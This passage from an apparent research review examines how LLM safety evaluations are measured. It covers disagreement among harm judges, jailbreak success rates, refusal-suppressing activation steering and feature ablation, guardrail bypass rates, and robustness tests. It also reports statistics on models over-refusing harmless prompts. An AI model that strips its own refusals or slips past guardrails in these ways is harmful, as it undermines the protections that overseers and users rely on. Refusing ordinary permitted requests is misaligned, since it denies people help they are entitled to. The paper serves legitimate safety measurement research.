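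Two of the judges ranked the two models' safety in opposite order. According to the HarmBench classifier, the attack succeeded on 4.4% of Llama 2's responses and 1.9% of Llama 3's. According to OpenAI's moderation tool, the rates were 3.5% and 7.7%. The human labels gave 4.2% and 5.0%, which is no real difference. The classifier missed most of the successful attacks on Llama 3, usually on requests for fake news or fake reviews. The moderation tool flagged 34 harmless responses from Llama 3, and 32 of these were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs and other weapons. The tool scores the response without the request, and it can mistake a refusal that mentions a bomb for a dangerous response. Only the moderation tool's difference remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

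The cutoff for counting a response as a success can affect the success rate as much as the choice of judge. One of the eight judges rated harmfulness from 1 to 5. Counting ratings of 3 or more as successes gave a rate of 4.6%, and counting only 5s gave 1.3%. For another judge, which rated from 0 to 10, moving the cutoff hardly changed the rate because nearly all its ratings were at one end of the scale or the other.

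Some findings hold despite these disagreements. The second attack, which uses activation steering to suppress refusals, succeeded far more often than the first under all eight judges. But on Llama 3 the gap ranged from 58 to 91 percentage points, depending on the judge. Any one judge's scores would be enough to show that the effect is large, but a reader could not compare its size with a figure from a paper that used a different judge. The experiment used English requests from one dataset, and another person might have labelled some responses differently.

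Beyer and colleagues compared two common judges on a much larger scale, using 5.27 million responses from 25 models and ten attacks. One judge was stricter throughout, as they expected, but the gap varied by up to 24 points across models and up to 25 points across attacks. They had no human labels for these responses, so they could not tell which judge was more accurate.

Researchers often do not choose a definition of harm. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 papers on red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses. Only five papers developed their own definition of harmfulness, while 23 gave none and another 18 relied on whatever the judge model had learned. A group that picks a judge for convenience also adopts that judge's definition of harm, often without describing it.

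### Five prompt sets and five scorers

The experiments above changed the judge but used one set of requests. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, varied both to find out which matters more. They took five benchmarks whose harm categories all derive from the usage policies of large AI providers, and separated each into its prompts and its scorer, which includes the judge model, its instructions, the rating scale and the threshold. They then scored the responses to every prompt set with every scorer, giving 25 combinations.

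The experiment used 13 open-weight models: four ordinary chat models, three versions altered to remove refusals, and six that other developers had trained further, some for finance or medicine. Each model answered each prompt once, and all five scorers received the same answer. Differences between scorers on one prompt set therefore cannot come from randomness in the model's replies.

The table shows how much the scorers differ on responses to one prompt set, ForbiddenQuestions. The shares are averages over the 13 models.

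| Scorer | What it treats as unsafe | Share of the same responses scored unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | Any kind of answer | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | An answer that is specific and convincing | About 45% |
| HarmEval | A response that raises an ethical concern | About 35% |
| HEx-PHI | Compliance that violates a policy, rated 4 or 5 out of 5 | About 29% |
| JailbreakBench | Specific harmful details | About 12% |

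The ForbiddenQuestions scorer gave similarly high scores to the other prompt sets. Khan and Hadfield-Menell left it out of the analyses that depend on differences between models, because it scores nearly every model as unsafe.

They measured how much a model's unsafe rate varied when they changed the scorer but kept the prompts fixed. The median standard deviation was 0.155, or 15.5 percentage points. When they changed the prompts but kept the scorer fixed, the median was 0.099. Changing the scorer made the larger difference for 8 of the 13 models, especially those with their refusals removed and those trained for a specialized field. The two effects were closer for ordinary chat models.

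The researchers call this comparison "suggestive rather than conclusive" because the sample is small. Thirteen models gave a borderline p-value of 0.05 in a one-sided test, and five models went the other way. The design also treats each scorer as a single package, so it cannot show whether the judge model, its instructions or the threshold is responsible. The experiment does establish that neither source of variation is negligible. A core outcome set that fixed only the prompts, or only the judge, would leave differences of around ten points or more between laboratories testing the same model.

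Some scorers were steadier than others. When the prompts changed, unsafe rates varied by only 0.056 with JailbreakBench's scorer, which requires specific harmful details, compared with 0.142 with StrongREJECT's. A steady scorer isn't necessarily accurate, though, since one that gave every response the same verdict would be perfectly steady. The scorers agreed most on responses to the StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench prompts, whose creators had selected requests with specific answers that a model could realistically give. They agreed least on responses to HarmEval's prompts, which its creators had filtered for toxic wording. Designers of a core set could therefore reduce their dependence on the judge by choosing prompts with clear answers.

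Rankings were stable only at the extremes. The safest model, a version of Google's Gemma, always ranked in the top three for safety, and two of the models without refusals always ranked in the bottom four. In the middle, a model's position depended heavily on the combination of prompts and scorer. One finance model moved across nine of the 13 positions, and a medical model moved across six. A comparison of two moderately effective interventions would probably have the same problem, because the differences between the interventions would be small relative to the differences between scorers.

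Khan and Hadfield-Menell also asked whether a category name means the same thing on different benchmarks. For each category, they calculated how similarly the benchmarks rank the 13 models, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. They compared this with how similarly a single benchmark ranks the models on different categories. If "privacy" names one property, two privacy tests should rank the models more similarly than a privacy test and a malware test do.

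For fraud, the correlation between benchmarks (0.842) was slightly higher than the correlation between categories (0.813). For privacy, it was much lower (0.290 against 0.685). The correlation between benchmarks was also low for political campaigning (0.372) and for the category covering hate, harassment and violence (0.387). It exceeded the correlation between categories in only four of the ten categories, always by a small margin. Even the agreement on fraud may largely reflect a general tendency of some models to refuse more requests of every kind.

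The researchers read the prompts that divided the scorers most and found borderline cases, such as questions about how someone could use surveillance cameras to obtain private information. Some scorers penalise any substantial explanation, while others penalise only usable instructions. But the researchers matched the categories by name, so the privacy prompts on two benchmarks may also cover different things. They describe the analysis as exploratory. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) also suggests that scorers apply different standards. Its model judges gave fairly similar verdicts on violence, but on advice in regulated fields, one judge rated most responses unsafe on the ground that a language model should not give such advice at all.

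### Over-refusal depends on the benchmark

Judges agree much more about refusals than about harm. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) had two judge models from different developers score 21 open-weight models on four benchmarks. The correlation between the judges was 0.990 for over-refusal and 0.356 for harmful compliance. Many of the harmful compliance rates were close to zero, which can lower a correlation by itself, but the judges' rates could also differ about tenfold, as when one put a Llama model's rate at 0.11% and the other at 1.12%. The judges disagreed mainly about answers with disclaimers or indirect help.

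Over-refusal is hard to measure because the result depends heavily on which harmless prompts the researchers choose. The next table compares two studies. In *FalseReject*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) averaged the refusal rates of one fixed group of models on five datasets. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) tested six commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in August 2026, and counted a refusal only when two judges agreed.

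| Harmless prompts | Zhang and colleagues: average refusal rate | Jordan: lowest to highest of six models |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 12.1% | 0.4% to 2.8% |
| OKTest | 19.8% | 0.3% to 1.7% |
| PHTest | 14.0% | 1.5% to 5.7% |
| OR-Bench | 6.2% | 6.2% to 32.8% (hard subset only) |
| FalseReject | 40.5% | 15.2% to 45.2% |

Part of the variation comes from how the datasets' creators selected prompts. Zhang and colleagues kept a prompt for FalseReject only if at least one of a group of models had refused it, which makes high refusal rates on the dataset likely. Models refuse prompts in the hard subset of OR-Bench much more often than typical prompts in the full collection. These figures are refusal rates on particular collections of difficult prompts, not estimates of how often a model refuses ordinary users, so readers can't interpret a result such as "over-refusal was 5%" without knowing which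 prompts were used.

Over-refusal benchmarks differ in more than difficulty, since they rank models in different orders. Al Hasan and Biswas found that Airavata, a 7-billion-parameter model, refused 40.7% of the harmless prompts on OR-Bench, while Teuken, a model of the same size, refused 4.6%. On XSTest the order was reversed, with Airavata refusing 1.6% and Teuken 11.1%. *SSP-Bench* (2026) compared several existing tests with its own test of over-refusal, using a correlation that is 1 when two tests rank the models identically, 0 when the rankings are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. The correlation was 0.596 for OR-Bench and −0.163 for XSTest. An intervention could therefore appear to increase over-refusal on one benchmark but not the other.

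Old tests can also become too easy. The six models in Jordan's study refused almost nothing on XSTest, so the test could hardly show whether an intervention had reduced over-refusal. It could still detect an intervention that made a model refuse plainly harmless prompts, but a milder increase in over-refusal might appear only on harder prompts. XSTest is still commonly used, including in some of the steering papers from the previous section.

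Beyer and colleagues see the opposite fault in some of the harder sets. They cite an OR-Bench prompt that asks for help writing an email resembling a phishing attempt, supposedly to learn the warning signs. Some developers would want their model to refuse this, so a refusal is not clearly an error. Beyer and colleagues prefer prompts that are unmistakably harmless but likely to mislead a model, such as one asking how to stab a balloon. Deciding which prompts are harmless is a value judgement as well as a technical one, and anyone designing a core set would have to make it openly.

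The way researchers detect refusals matters less than the choice of prompts but can still distort comparisons. Over all 7,664 prompts in Jordan's study, including some harmful ones, matching refusal phrases gave a refusal rate of 32.8% for GPT-5 mini, while the judges gave 20.9%. This model often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers. For Claude Opus 5, phrase matching gave 7.0% and the judges 11.5%, because it tends to refuse in a conversational style. GPT-5 mini therefore appears to refuse almost five times as often as Claude Opus 5 under phrase matching, but less than twice as often under the judges' scoring.

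Guardrail studies also have to define what counts as a refusal. On the hard subset of OR-Bench, Opus 5 itself refused 6.2% of the prompts, the lowest rate of the six models. Anthropic's separate filter stopped another 17.4% before or during the model's answer. Counting both raises the rate to 23.6%, the third highest. Jordan separated the two because the study was about the model's own behaviour. In a guardrail study, counting only the refusals that the model writes would leave out the effect being tested, and a user who gets no answer has little reason to care which component stopped it.

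### What a core outcome set has to fix

A core outcome set must first define success, because an outcome name such as "attack success" leaves the definition open. Wan and colleagues separate whether the model did what the request asked from whether its output could cause harm, two questions that judges tend to mix. Their guideline treats these questions differently by type of request. Instructions for a weapon count even if they would not work, while a fake news story counts only if it could plausibly do damage. Others may draw the line elsewhere, but two papers that draw it differently have different estimands, and a better judge will not make their results comparable.

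The set must also fix the requests, the number of attempts at each, and the rule for combining the attempts. Beyer and colleagues show that it must fix the model's technical settings too. They ran one attack on one Llama model under several reasonable configurations, changing details such as the numerical precision and the template that formats the conversation. The attack's success rate ranged from 71% to 85%, and leaving out the system prompt lowered it to 47%. These differences are as large as many of the gains that papers on interventions report.

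A larger test set can reduce sampling error, but it doesn't correct for bias in the judge. With 75 successes in 150 requests, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 42% to 58%. A core set could therefore specify a minimum number of requests.

Khan and Hadfield-Menell recommend reporting the judge's model and version, its settings and instructions, the scale, the threshold, and evidence of its accuracy. The formula for judge error implies that a study of an intervention needs separate evidence of accuracy for responses with and without the intervention. Beyer and colleagues suggest that people check about 100 responses for each new attack or defence. That would expose a judge that fails badly on the new kind of text, but it wouldn't be enough to correct precisely for the judge's errors, because a false positive rate of 10% estimated from 100 harmless responses has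 a margin of error of about six percentage points either way.

Results for different kinds of harm should be reported separately where the evidence shows that benchmarks disagree, as it does for privacy, because a single overall safety score would hide the disagreement. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) estimated how reliably a combined score from four benchmarks would rank models, on a scale from 0 (useless) to 1 (perfect). The estimate was 0.251, with a confidence interval from 0 to 0.879. This interval is too wide to show whether the combined score would be useless or quite good, so there is no basis yet for relying on one.

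Fixing all these choices has a drawback, because a core set that froze today's judge would hold back improvements in judging. Beyer and colleagues acknowledge that research on image generation advanced quickly with metrics known to be flawed, and that judges for language models are improving because researchers keep replacing them. The ForbiddenQuestions scorer shows how a frozen judge can fail, since it relies on a much older model and now labels nearly every response unsafe. XSTest has aged in the opposite direction. Developers of core sets in medicine also have to choose and revise their instruments, but those instruments, such as rating scales for anxiety, do not usually become obsolete within two years.

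A set could reduce this conflict by numbering each version of its instruments and requiring researchers to keep every response, including those from failed attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues found that they could not repair published comparisons because the original researchers had not kept detailed enough records. With the responses on file, anyone could apply a new judge to old studies and see how much the results change. Responses from a single attempt at each request would still not show what happens over a hundred attempts, so researchers have to choose the right number of attempts before the experiment starts.

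## Experiments that measure benefits and side effects together

Even an accurate attack success rate describes only one effect of an intervention. Steering a model towards honesty, for example, may also change how often it refuses requests or flatters the user, and researchers must measure those outcomes on the same steered model to find out. Several groups measured benefits and side effects together in 2025 and 2026, mostly for activation steering and in one case for guardrails.

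### Steering for one purpose can change another

Even steering for an output format can weaken safety. *Steering Externalities* (2026) steered a model towards answering in JSON, a structured data format. An automated jailbreak called TAP then succeeded on 26% of harmful requests, up from 20%. Steering towards general compliance with instructions raised TAP's success rate to 34%. A developer who checked only for valid JSON would have recorded a success and missed the loss of protection.

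In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in six open-weight models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They built steering vectors for traits such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness, and applied each at several strengths in both directions. They sent the models harmful requests, either plainly or with one of two simple attacks. One attack forbids apologies and disclaimers, and the other makes the model begin its answer with a fixed sentence. On plain requests, steering usually changed the attack success rate by less than 15 percentage points. Under attack, some vectors changed it by more than 30 points; the largest rise was 57 points and the largest fall was 50.

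A trait's name was a poor predictor of how steering towards it affected attacks. Steering towards sycophancy generally made attacks more successful, as one might expect of a more compliant model, but steering towards coordination with other AI systems made them less successful. The effect was easier to predict from how closely a vector's direction matched that of the model's refusal vector. Under the set-sentence attack, this similarity accounted for at least 85% of the variation in the vectors' effects in five of the six models, but almost none in the smallest model.

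To test whether the overlap causes the effect, Li and colleagues removed the part of each vector that lay along the refusal direction and steered again. The average change in attack success shrank by only 11% to 25%, depending on the model. The overlap is therefore part of the cause, but most of the effect remains unexplained. They suggest that refusal may involve several directions, or that later layers may restore the removed part.

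The same overlap affects harmless requests. In the Qwen models, a vector for opposition to LGBTQ rights pointed towards refusal. It lowered attack success but also sharply increased refusals of harmless requests. A study that reported only attack success could have presented this vector as a safety improvement.

### Scoring the target and everything else

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, turned such side effects into a score. They apply a steering method to one target, such as hallucination, then test the steered model on 18 datasets that also cover bias, sycophancy, reasoning, honesty, and moral and political judgements. Each dataset gives a score from 0 to 1. They summarise the results in two numbers:

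effectiveness = average over the target's datasets of (steered score − original score) / (1 − original score)

entanglement = √(average over all other datasets of (steered score − original score)²)

Effectiveness is the gain on the target as a share of the room for improvement. Suppose steering raises a model's score on a hallucination test from 0.60 to 0.70. The room for improvement was 0.40, so effectiveness is 0.10 / 0.40, or 25%. The same gain from 0.80 would count as 50%, because the remaining errors are presumably harder to remove.

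Entanglement measures how much the model's scores change on the datasets that the intervention doesn't target. Suppose there are four such datasets, and the score falls by 0.10 on sycophancy, rises by 0.10 on bias and stays the same on the other two. The average change is zero, which hides both shifts. Squaring the changes before averaging keeps them from cancelling out, so entanglement is √((0.01 + 0.01 + 0 + 0) / 4), or about 0.07. Siu and colleagues don't divide these changes by the room for improvement, because a tiny change on a dataset where the model already scores 0.99 would then look very large.

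The entanglement score counts improvements as damage and dilutes a large change on a single dataset. If one of sixteen scores falls by 0.40 and the rest do not change, entanglement is only 0.10. Readers still need the separate results to know what went wrong.

Siu and colleagues tested five steering methods on Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They steered the models to hallucinate less, show less bias and stop refusing harmful requests, so their refusal results describe an attack rather than a defence. They did not try to strengthen refusal, because earlier work had found that adding the refusal vector makes a model refuse everything, and the unsteered models already complied with fewer than 5% of the harmful requests.

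The two best methods for removing refusals closed more than half of the available gap in Llama and Qwen, while no method reached 20% effectiveness against bias. Reasoning scores barely changed, with entanglement below 2% for every target. Social behaviours, such as sycophancy, and moral and political judgements changed most, by about 5% in two of the models and more than 10% in Llama. The worst decline in a social behaviour was 76%. Steering against hallucination also shifted the models' political opinions, which few developers working on hallucination would think to test. These shifts ranged from 25% to the right to 28% to the left.

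The researchers also compare methods by dividing effectiveness by entanglement, but a method with a weak effect can still have a good ratio. Two methods, LAT and ACE, had similar ratios, with LAT scoring 8.4 for reducing bias in Qwen and ACE scoring 7.9 for removing refusals from Llama. Yet LAT's effectiveness in that test was below 20%, while ACE's was above 50%.

### What different frameworks leave out

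*Does Steering Break Your Model?* introduced SteerScope, a test suite that groups 15 metrics into seven dimensions. Four cover steering's effects on the model: how strongly the target concept appears, the quality of the language, the model's ability at ordinary tasks, and its safety and reliability. The other three cover the steering method: whether its effect carries over to other languages, how many training examples it needs, and how much the result depends on which examples the researcher picks.

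The researchers applied 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, to two Gemma 2 models. The methods targeted 500 general concepts rather than safety behaviours, so the results are only indirect evidence about safety interventions. The researchers averaged the 11 side effects with equal weight and plotted the average against the strength of the target concept. No steering method made a model express the concept more strongly than a well-written prompt did without also causing more side effects. The steering method A-PSR had clearly beaten prompting on an older score that covers only the concept, relevance and fluency, but it lost that advantage when the longer list of outcomes was used.

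*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a review of guardrails, uses three axes instead. It measures security by the attack success rate and the share of attacks that the guardrail itself lets through, efficiency by added delay and memory, and utility by the share of harmless requests that the guardrail wrongly blocks. The review tested nine guardrails in 13 configurations against nine attacks on two models. The figures below are for Llama 3 8B.

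The two security measures differ because a model may refuse a request that its guardrail has missed. When Llama Guard screened the prompts, it let through 70% of the attacks on average, yet only 22.7% succeeded, compared with 23.7% without any guardrail. Nearly all of the protection came from the model's own training, and a paper that reported only the 22.7% would have credited the guardrail with it.

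The next table shows which outcomes each of the three frameworks includes.

| Outcome | Siu and colleagues | *Does Steering Break Your Model?* | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance with harmful requests | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Refusal or blocking of harmless requests | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fluency | No | Yes | No |
| Knowledge or reasoning | Yes | Yes | No |
| Bias | Yes | Yes | No |
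| Truthfulness | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sycophancy and similar behaviour | Yes | No | No |
| Moral and political judgements | Yes | No | No |
| Delay and memory | No | No | Yes |

Harmful compliance is the only outcome that all three include. Some of the gaps make sense, since a guardrail that only blocks text cannot make a model worse at arithmetic, but others are harder to defend. For example, SmoothLLM, one of the guardrails in the review, scrambles some of the characters in a prompt before the model reads it. This could make the model's answers worse, which a count of wrongly blocked requests would not measure.

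No guardrail was best on every measure. When GuardReasoner screened prompts, it cut average attack success to 13.5%, the lowest figure, but it was slow and needed the most memory. One version of SelfDefend blocked 22.1% of the harmless prompts from OR-Bench. SmoothLLM raised average attack success to 30.3%, above the rate with no guardrail.

Wang and colleagues then rescaled five metrics to run from 0 to 1 and averaged them. Prompt Guard came first because it is fast and small, although it let through 60% of the attacks. GuardReasoner's prompt-screening version came last, behind SmoothLLM. The ranking depends heavily on the choice of metrics. Leaving delay and memory out of the average moves GuardReasoner's answer-screening version from eleventh of 13 to first. Leaving them out might be reasonable for a company with spare computing capacity, but not for one that needs instant replies. Readers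 can make that choice only if a paper publishes the score for each metric.

### Capability can stay the same while safety changes

Researchers often check for side effects with a knowledge test such as MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) examines a method that earlier researchers had recommended because it preserves MMLU scores. When fine-tuning data would teach a model a bad trait, the developer adds a steering vector for that trait during training, so that the model learns less of it, and removes the vector afterwards. Although this steering happens during training rather than at inference time, developers check both kinds with the same tests.

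Tang and colleagues used vectors for hallucination and sycophancy on three models and varied the strength from 0 to 3. The table compares results at strengths 0 and 3. The attacks come from HarmBench, and the XSTest column gives compliance with the unsafe prompts in that dataset.

| Model | Hallucination: HarmBench attack success | Sycophancy: HarmBench attack success | Sycophancy: XSTest unsafe compliance | MMLU, lowest to highest |
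|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% to 22.0% | 8.2% to 11.9% | 8.5% to about 6.5% | 58.0% to 62.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% to 4.4% | 20% to 14% | Slight rise | 69.6% to 70.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% to 6.3% | 48% to 48% | 42% to 59% | 74.7% to 76.2% |

The hallucination vector lowered attack success by 39 to 85 percentage points. MMLU scores varied by at most 2.1 points for any one model and trait, and the coherence of the text held steady or rose slightly. The vector had much less effect on hallucination, its intended target, and the models still expressed that trait at a rate of 70% or more. The sycophancy vector produced smaller changes with no consistent direction. For every model, at least two safety benchmarks gave conflicting results.

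An MMLU score cannot rule out changes in attack success because it measures knowledge, while attack success depends on whether the model complies with harmful requests. A model can answer exam questions about organic chemistry equally well whether it would refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent or give full instructions. Coherence scores cannot rule out such changes either, because a refusal and a dangerous recipe can both be coherent.

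The fall in attack success may not be a benefit either. Fine-tuning on the hallucination data seems to have weakened the models' refusals, and the steering may largely have prevented that damage. Tang and colleagues also did not test harmless requests, so the models may have become more likely to refuse any request. Each result comes from a single run without a confidence interval, so the rise from 8.2% to 11.9% could be noise, though the fall of 85 points is unlikely to be.

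### When the output is broken

Strong steering can badly damage a model's prose, and common measures of quality sometimes miss the damage. Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) compared three steering methods with prompting and fine-tuning in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*. They tested four models, each in a basic version and a version trained to follow instructions. They tried to make the models write about each of 60 concepts, such as carrots or the colour red, and, in separate tests, to make them less toxic. A judge model scored the text from 0 to 2 on success, fluency and how well it followed the original instruction.

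In the base models, steering that succeeded in adding a concept usually made the text much less fluent. One model steered towards carrots repeatedly wrote "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot". In the instruction-trained models, the text stayed fluent mainly because the steering had little effect. Prompting and fine-tuning were better at adding concepts, but steering was better at removing toxicity, which is closer to what a safety intervention has to do. A method's performance on one kind of task is therefore weak evidence of its performance on the other.

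Researchers commonly check fluency with perplexity, which measures how poorly another language model predicts a text. Macocco and colleagues found a correlation of zero between perplexity and the judge's fluency ratings. Endless repetition is easy to predict, so it gets a good perplexity score, while vivid, original prose can get a bad one. The number of different words divided by the total number of words had a correlation of 0.81 with the ratings. That measure worked because the typical failure in these experiments was repetition, so it might miss subtler damage from better methods.

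Broken text can also distort the measurement of harm. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) studied this in *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into thousands of features. Switching off the features linked to refusal is supposed to steer the model more precisely than adding or subtracting one vector. The researchers removed refusals both ways, and counted a response as a jailbreak only if Llama Guard labelled it unsafe and an automatic check found it coherent.

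With 3,200 features switched off in Gemma-2-9B, only 31% of its responses were coherent. One person read 30 of the incoherent responses that Llama Guard had labelled unsafe, and all 30 were broken text with no meaningful harmful content. Without the coherence check, they would have counted as successful attacks. The same person read 30 responses that passed the check after a milder intervention and judged 25 of them harmful.

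In the smaller Gemma-2-2B, the coherence check did not solve the problem. Among responses that passed the check with 1,600 features switched off, the jailbreak rate was 47.7% according to Llama Guard and 0.8% according to the HarmBench classifier. The two judges were much closer on ordinary steering of the same model, at 42.3% and 36.3%. The intervention had changed the judges' error rates, and a correction for judge error fails when that happens. The model with features switched off also scored 44 to 50 percentage points lower on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, than it did under ordinary steering of equal size.

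A safety intervention can appear effective because it has broken the model. If a filter or steering vector makes a model produce gibberish, a judge may correctly find no harmful content, and the attack success rate will be low. Li and colleagues gave their judge a third option besides "safe" and "jailbroken", for responses that make no sense. Reporting the share of these responses separately would show how much of a drop in harm comes from a model that no longer works.

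### Why all outcomes need the same operating point

As with a guardrail's threshold, researchers need to measure every outcome at the same steering strength. Luo, Liang and Xuan also ran their experiment in the protective direction, strengthening refusal in Gemma-2-9B. Without steering, the model complied with 90.8% of the harmful requests in their test and solved 70.0% of the GSM8K problems. The table shows what happened as they increased the steering strength, which is the size of the change to the activations relative to their original size. The table's values are interpolated between the settings they ran.

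| Size of change | Ordinary steering: harmful compliance | Ordinary steering: mathematics | Sparse features: harmful compliance | Sparse features: mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 36.3% | 67.1% | 17.3% | 51.3% |
| 0.30 | 29.1% | 67.5% | 11.7% | 39.8% |
| 0.36 | 22.7% | 67.7% | 8.5% | 26.6% |
| 0.47 | 14.2% | 67.7% | 0.4% | 4.1% |

Suppose a paper on the sparse method reported harmful compliance at the strongest setting (0.4%) and the mathematics score at the weakest (51.3%). Readers might consider the loss of ability acceptable, not knowing that the model solves only 4.1% of the problems at the strongest setting. Both published numbers would be accurate, so readers could detect the mismatch, whether deliberate or accidental, only if the paper stated the setting beside each result.

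Which method looks better also depends on the setting. In every row of the table, the sparse method prevents more harm than ordinary steering. But ordinary steering at 0.47 results in less harmful compliance than the sparse method at 0.24 (14.2% against 17.3%) and a higher mathematics score (67.7% against 51.3%). Comparing methods at the same nominal strength is therefore unfair if one of them does more damage per unit of strength. A fairer approach is to adjust each method to reach the same level of harm and then compare the side effects.

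Ordinary steering appears to have almost no side effects in this table, but the table doesn't include over-refusal. Siu and colleagues chose not to test this kind of steering because others had seen it cause blanket refusal. The two findings are compatible, since a model that refuses most harmless requests could still do well at mathematics. Determining how useful the steered model is would require testing it on harmless requests at the same settings.

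An operating point includes where an intervention acts as well as how strongly. When Luo, Liang and Xuan removed refusals from Gemma-2-9B, whether ordinary steering was more efficient than a sparse, single-layer method depended on where they applied the steering. For the same total change to the activations, the sparse method produced 7 to 10 percentage points more jailbreaks than ordinary steering spread over all layers. When they confined ordinary steering to the same single layer, it produced 3 to 29 points more than the sparse method.

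In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) offer a workable rule for choosing the layer, the strength and which tokens to steer. They pick the combination that most improves the target while keeping coherence at 90% or more of the normal model's level, and then test general ability at that setting. The targets were honesty and compassion in Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B, which had system prompts telling them to be deceptive or dismissive.

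Steering every token equally restored much of the lost honesty and compassion in Llama and met the coherence rule, but it lowered scores on all three tests of ability. An intervention can therefore meet a minimum level of coherence and still make a model less capable. A selective method, which corrects a token only when its activations fall on the wrong side of a boundary, restored the traits with much less loss of ability. Side effects therefore depend on how the steering is done. The researchers did not test attack success or over-refusal, which the selective method might also worsen.

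The rule for choosing the setting can change the results. Siu and colleagues normally discarded any setting that altered the model's word probabilities too much on ordinary instructions. When they dropped this filter and chose settings only for effectiveness, they got better results on refusal and hallucination, but entanglement often more than doubled. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* used the same prompts to choose each method's strength and to score it, and acknowledges that this may make the results look better than they should.

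That paper reports the whole curve of benefit against side effects rather than a single point, which can favour one method by luck or design. This adds expense because every test must be rerun at each added intervention strength. The paper ran its more expensive tests on only 50 of the 500 concepts. A group with a smaller budget could fix one operating point in advance for its main claim, measure every outcome there, and repeat only the tests of harm and over-refusal at a weaker and a stronger setting.

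## Tests of whether protection holds under new conditions

An intervention can do well on every outcome at one operating point and still fail when conditions change. Researchers can test separately whether protection holds for new requests, on other models, against repeated or adapted attempts, and in combination with other safeguards. A good result on one of these tests is weak evidence about the others, since a filter that recognises new requests may still fail on the fiftieth attempt.

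### New requests

A guardrail may score well on a public test because its developers trained it on the same or similar prompts. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, looked for signs of this by testing ten guardrails on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. All ten were less accurate on the new prompts. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell the least, by 6.5 percentage points.

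Besides being older, the public set has a larger share of harmless prompts. It has roughly 500, compared with 10 in the new set, so a guardrail that never flagged anything would score about 38% on the public set and 7% on the new one. This difference explains only part of Qwen3Guard's fall, because its scores imply that it caught more than 80% of the harmful public prompts and at most 36% of the harmful new ones. The new prompts may also have been harder for any guardrail, whatever its training data. Young suspects, but did not show, that the guardrails had seen the public prompts in training.

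A small fall does not guarantee quality either, because a guardrail that misses most harmful prompts in both sets would also show a small fall. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B and one other guardrail sometimes wrote harmful content in reply to prompts they were supposed to classify.

### Changed conditions at one fixed setting

If researchers retune an intervention for each new condition, they learn little about how it would perform in use, where nobody retunes it for every user. Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSteer-BENCH*, rule this out for steering methods. They choose a steering strength on separate calibration data, keep it for all later tests, and apply three conditions:

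- **Control:** the model must choose the intended answer with a probability of at least 0.70, and at least 0.15 higher than without steering. There are also minimum standards for accuracy and consistency.
- **Utility:** the average score on four tests of ordinary ability may fall by no more than two percentage points.
- **Robustness:** under each of six changes, the probability of the intended answer must stay at 80% or more of its normal value. The changes include translating the questions into Chinese, relabelling the options with numbers instead of letters, and presenting the question in encoded text.

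The researchers applied all three conditions to two methods for steering models towards refusal. Contrastive activation addition (CAA) uses the difference between two sets of average activations as the steering direction, while inference-time intervention (ITI) trains a simple classifier to find the direction. Each question had two possible answers.

| Model | Method | Probability of intended answer, without and with steering | Change in ability, percentage points | Lowest share of probability kept |
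|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | CAA | 0.65 to 0.77 | +1.5 | 66% |
| Llama-2-7B | ITI | 0.65 to 0.77 | −11.3 | 66% |
| Llama-2-13B | CAA | 0.67 to 0.75 | −0.5 | 64% |
| Llama-2-13B | ITI | 0.67 to 0.75 | −6.0 | 65% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | CAA | 0.62 to 0.66 | −1.8 | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ITI | 0.62 to 0.65 | −7.3 | 75% |
| Gemma-7B | CAA | 0.42 to 0.58 | +0.3 | 83% |
| Gemma-7B | ITI | 0.42 to 0.64 | −5.3 | 72% |

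All eight combinations of steering method and model failed the control condition. On the Llama and Qwen models, steering raised the probability too little. On Gemma, the rise was large enough, but the probability stayed below 0.70. CAA met the utility condition on all four models, while ITI met it on none. Only CAA on Gemma met the robustness condition.

Encoded text pushed all eight combinations to a probability between 0.46 and 0.51, about what a random choice between two answers would give. The one combination that passed, CAA on Gemma, fell to 0.48, which is 83% of its modest normal value of 0.58. CAA on Llama-2-7B failed despite scoring higher, at 0.51, because it had started from 0.77. Measuring robustness as a share of normal performance therefore favours methods that had little effect to lose. The measure also does not compare the steered model with an unsteered one under the same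 change, so it cannot separate a failure of steering from a model's inability to read encoded text.

The verdicts also depend on thresholds that Ding and colleagues set by inspecting development results, and another team might prefer different ones. Choosing a refusal from two options is easier to score than a real conversation, but less realistic. Still, the benchmark shows that researchers can test control, side effects and robustness at one setting, and the separate scores let readers apply their own thresholds.

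### Other models

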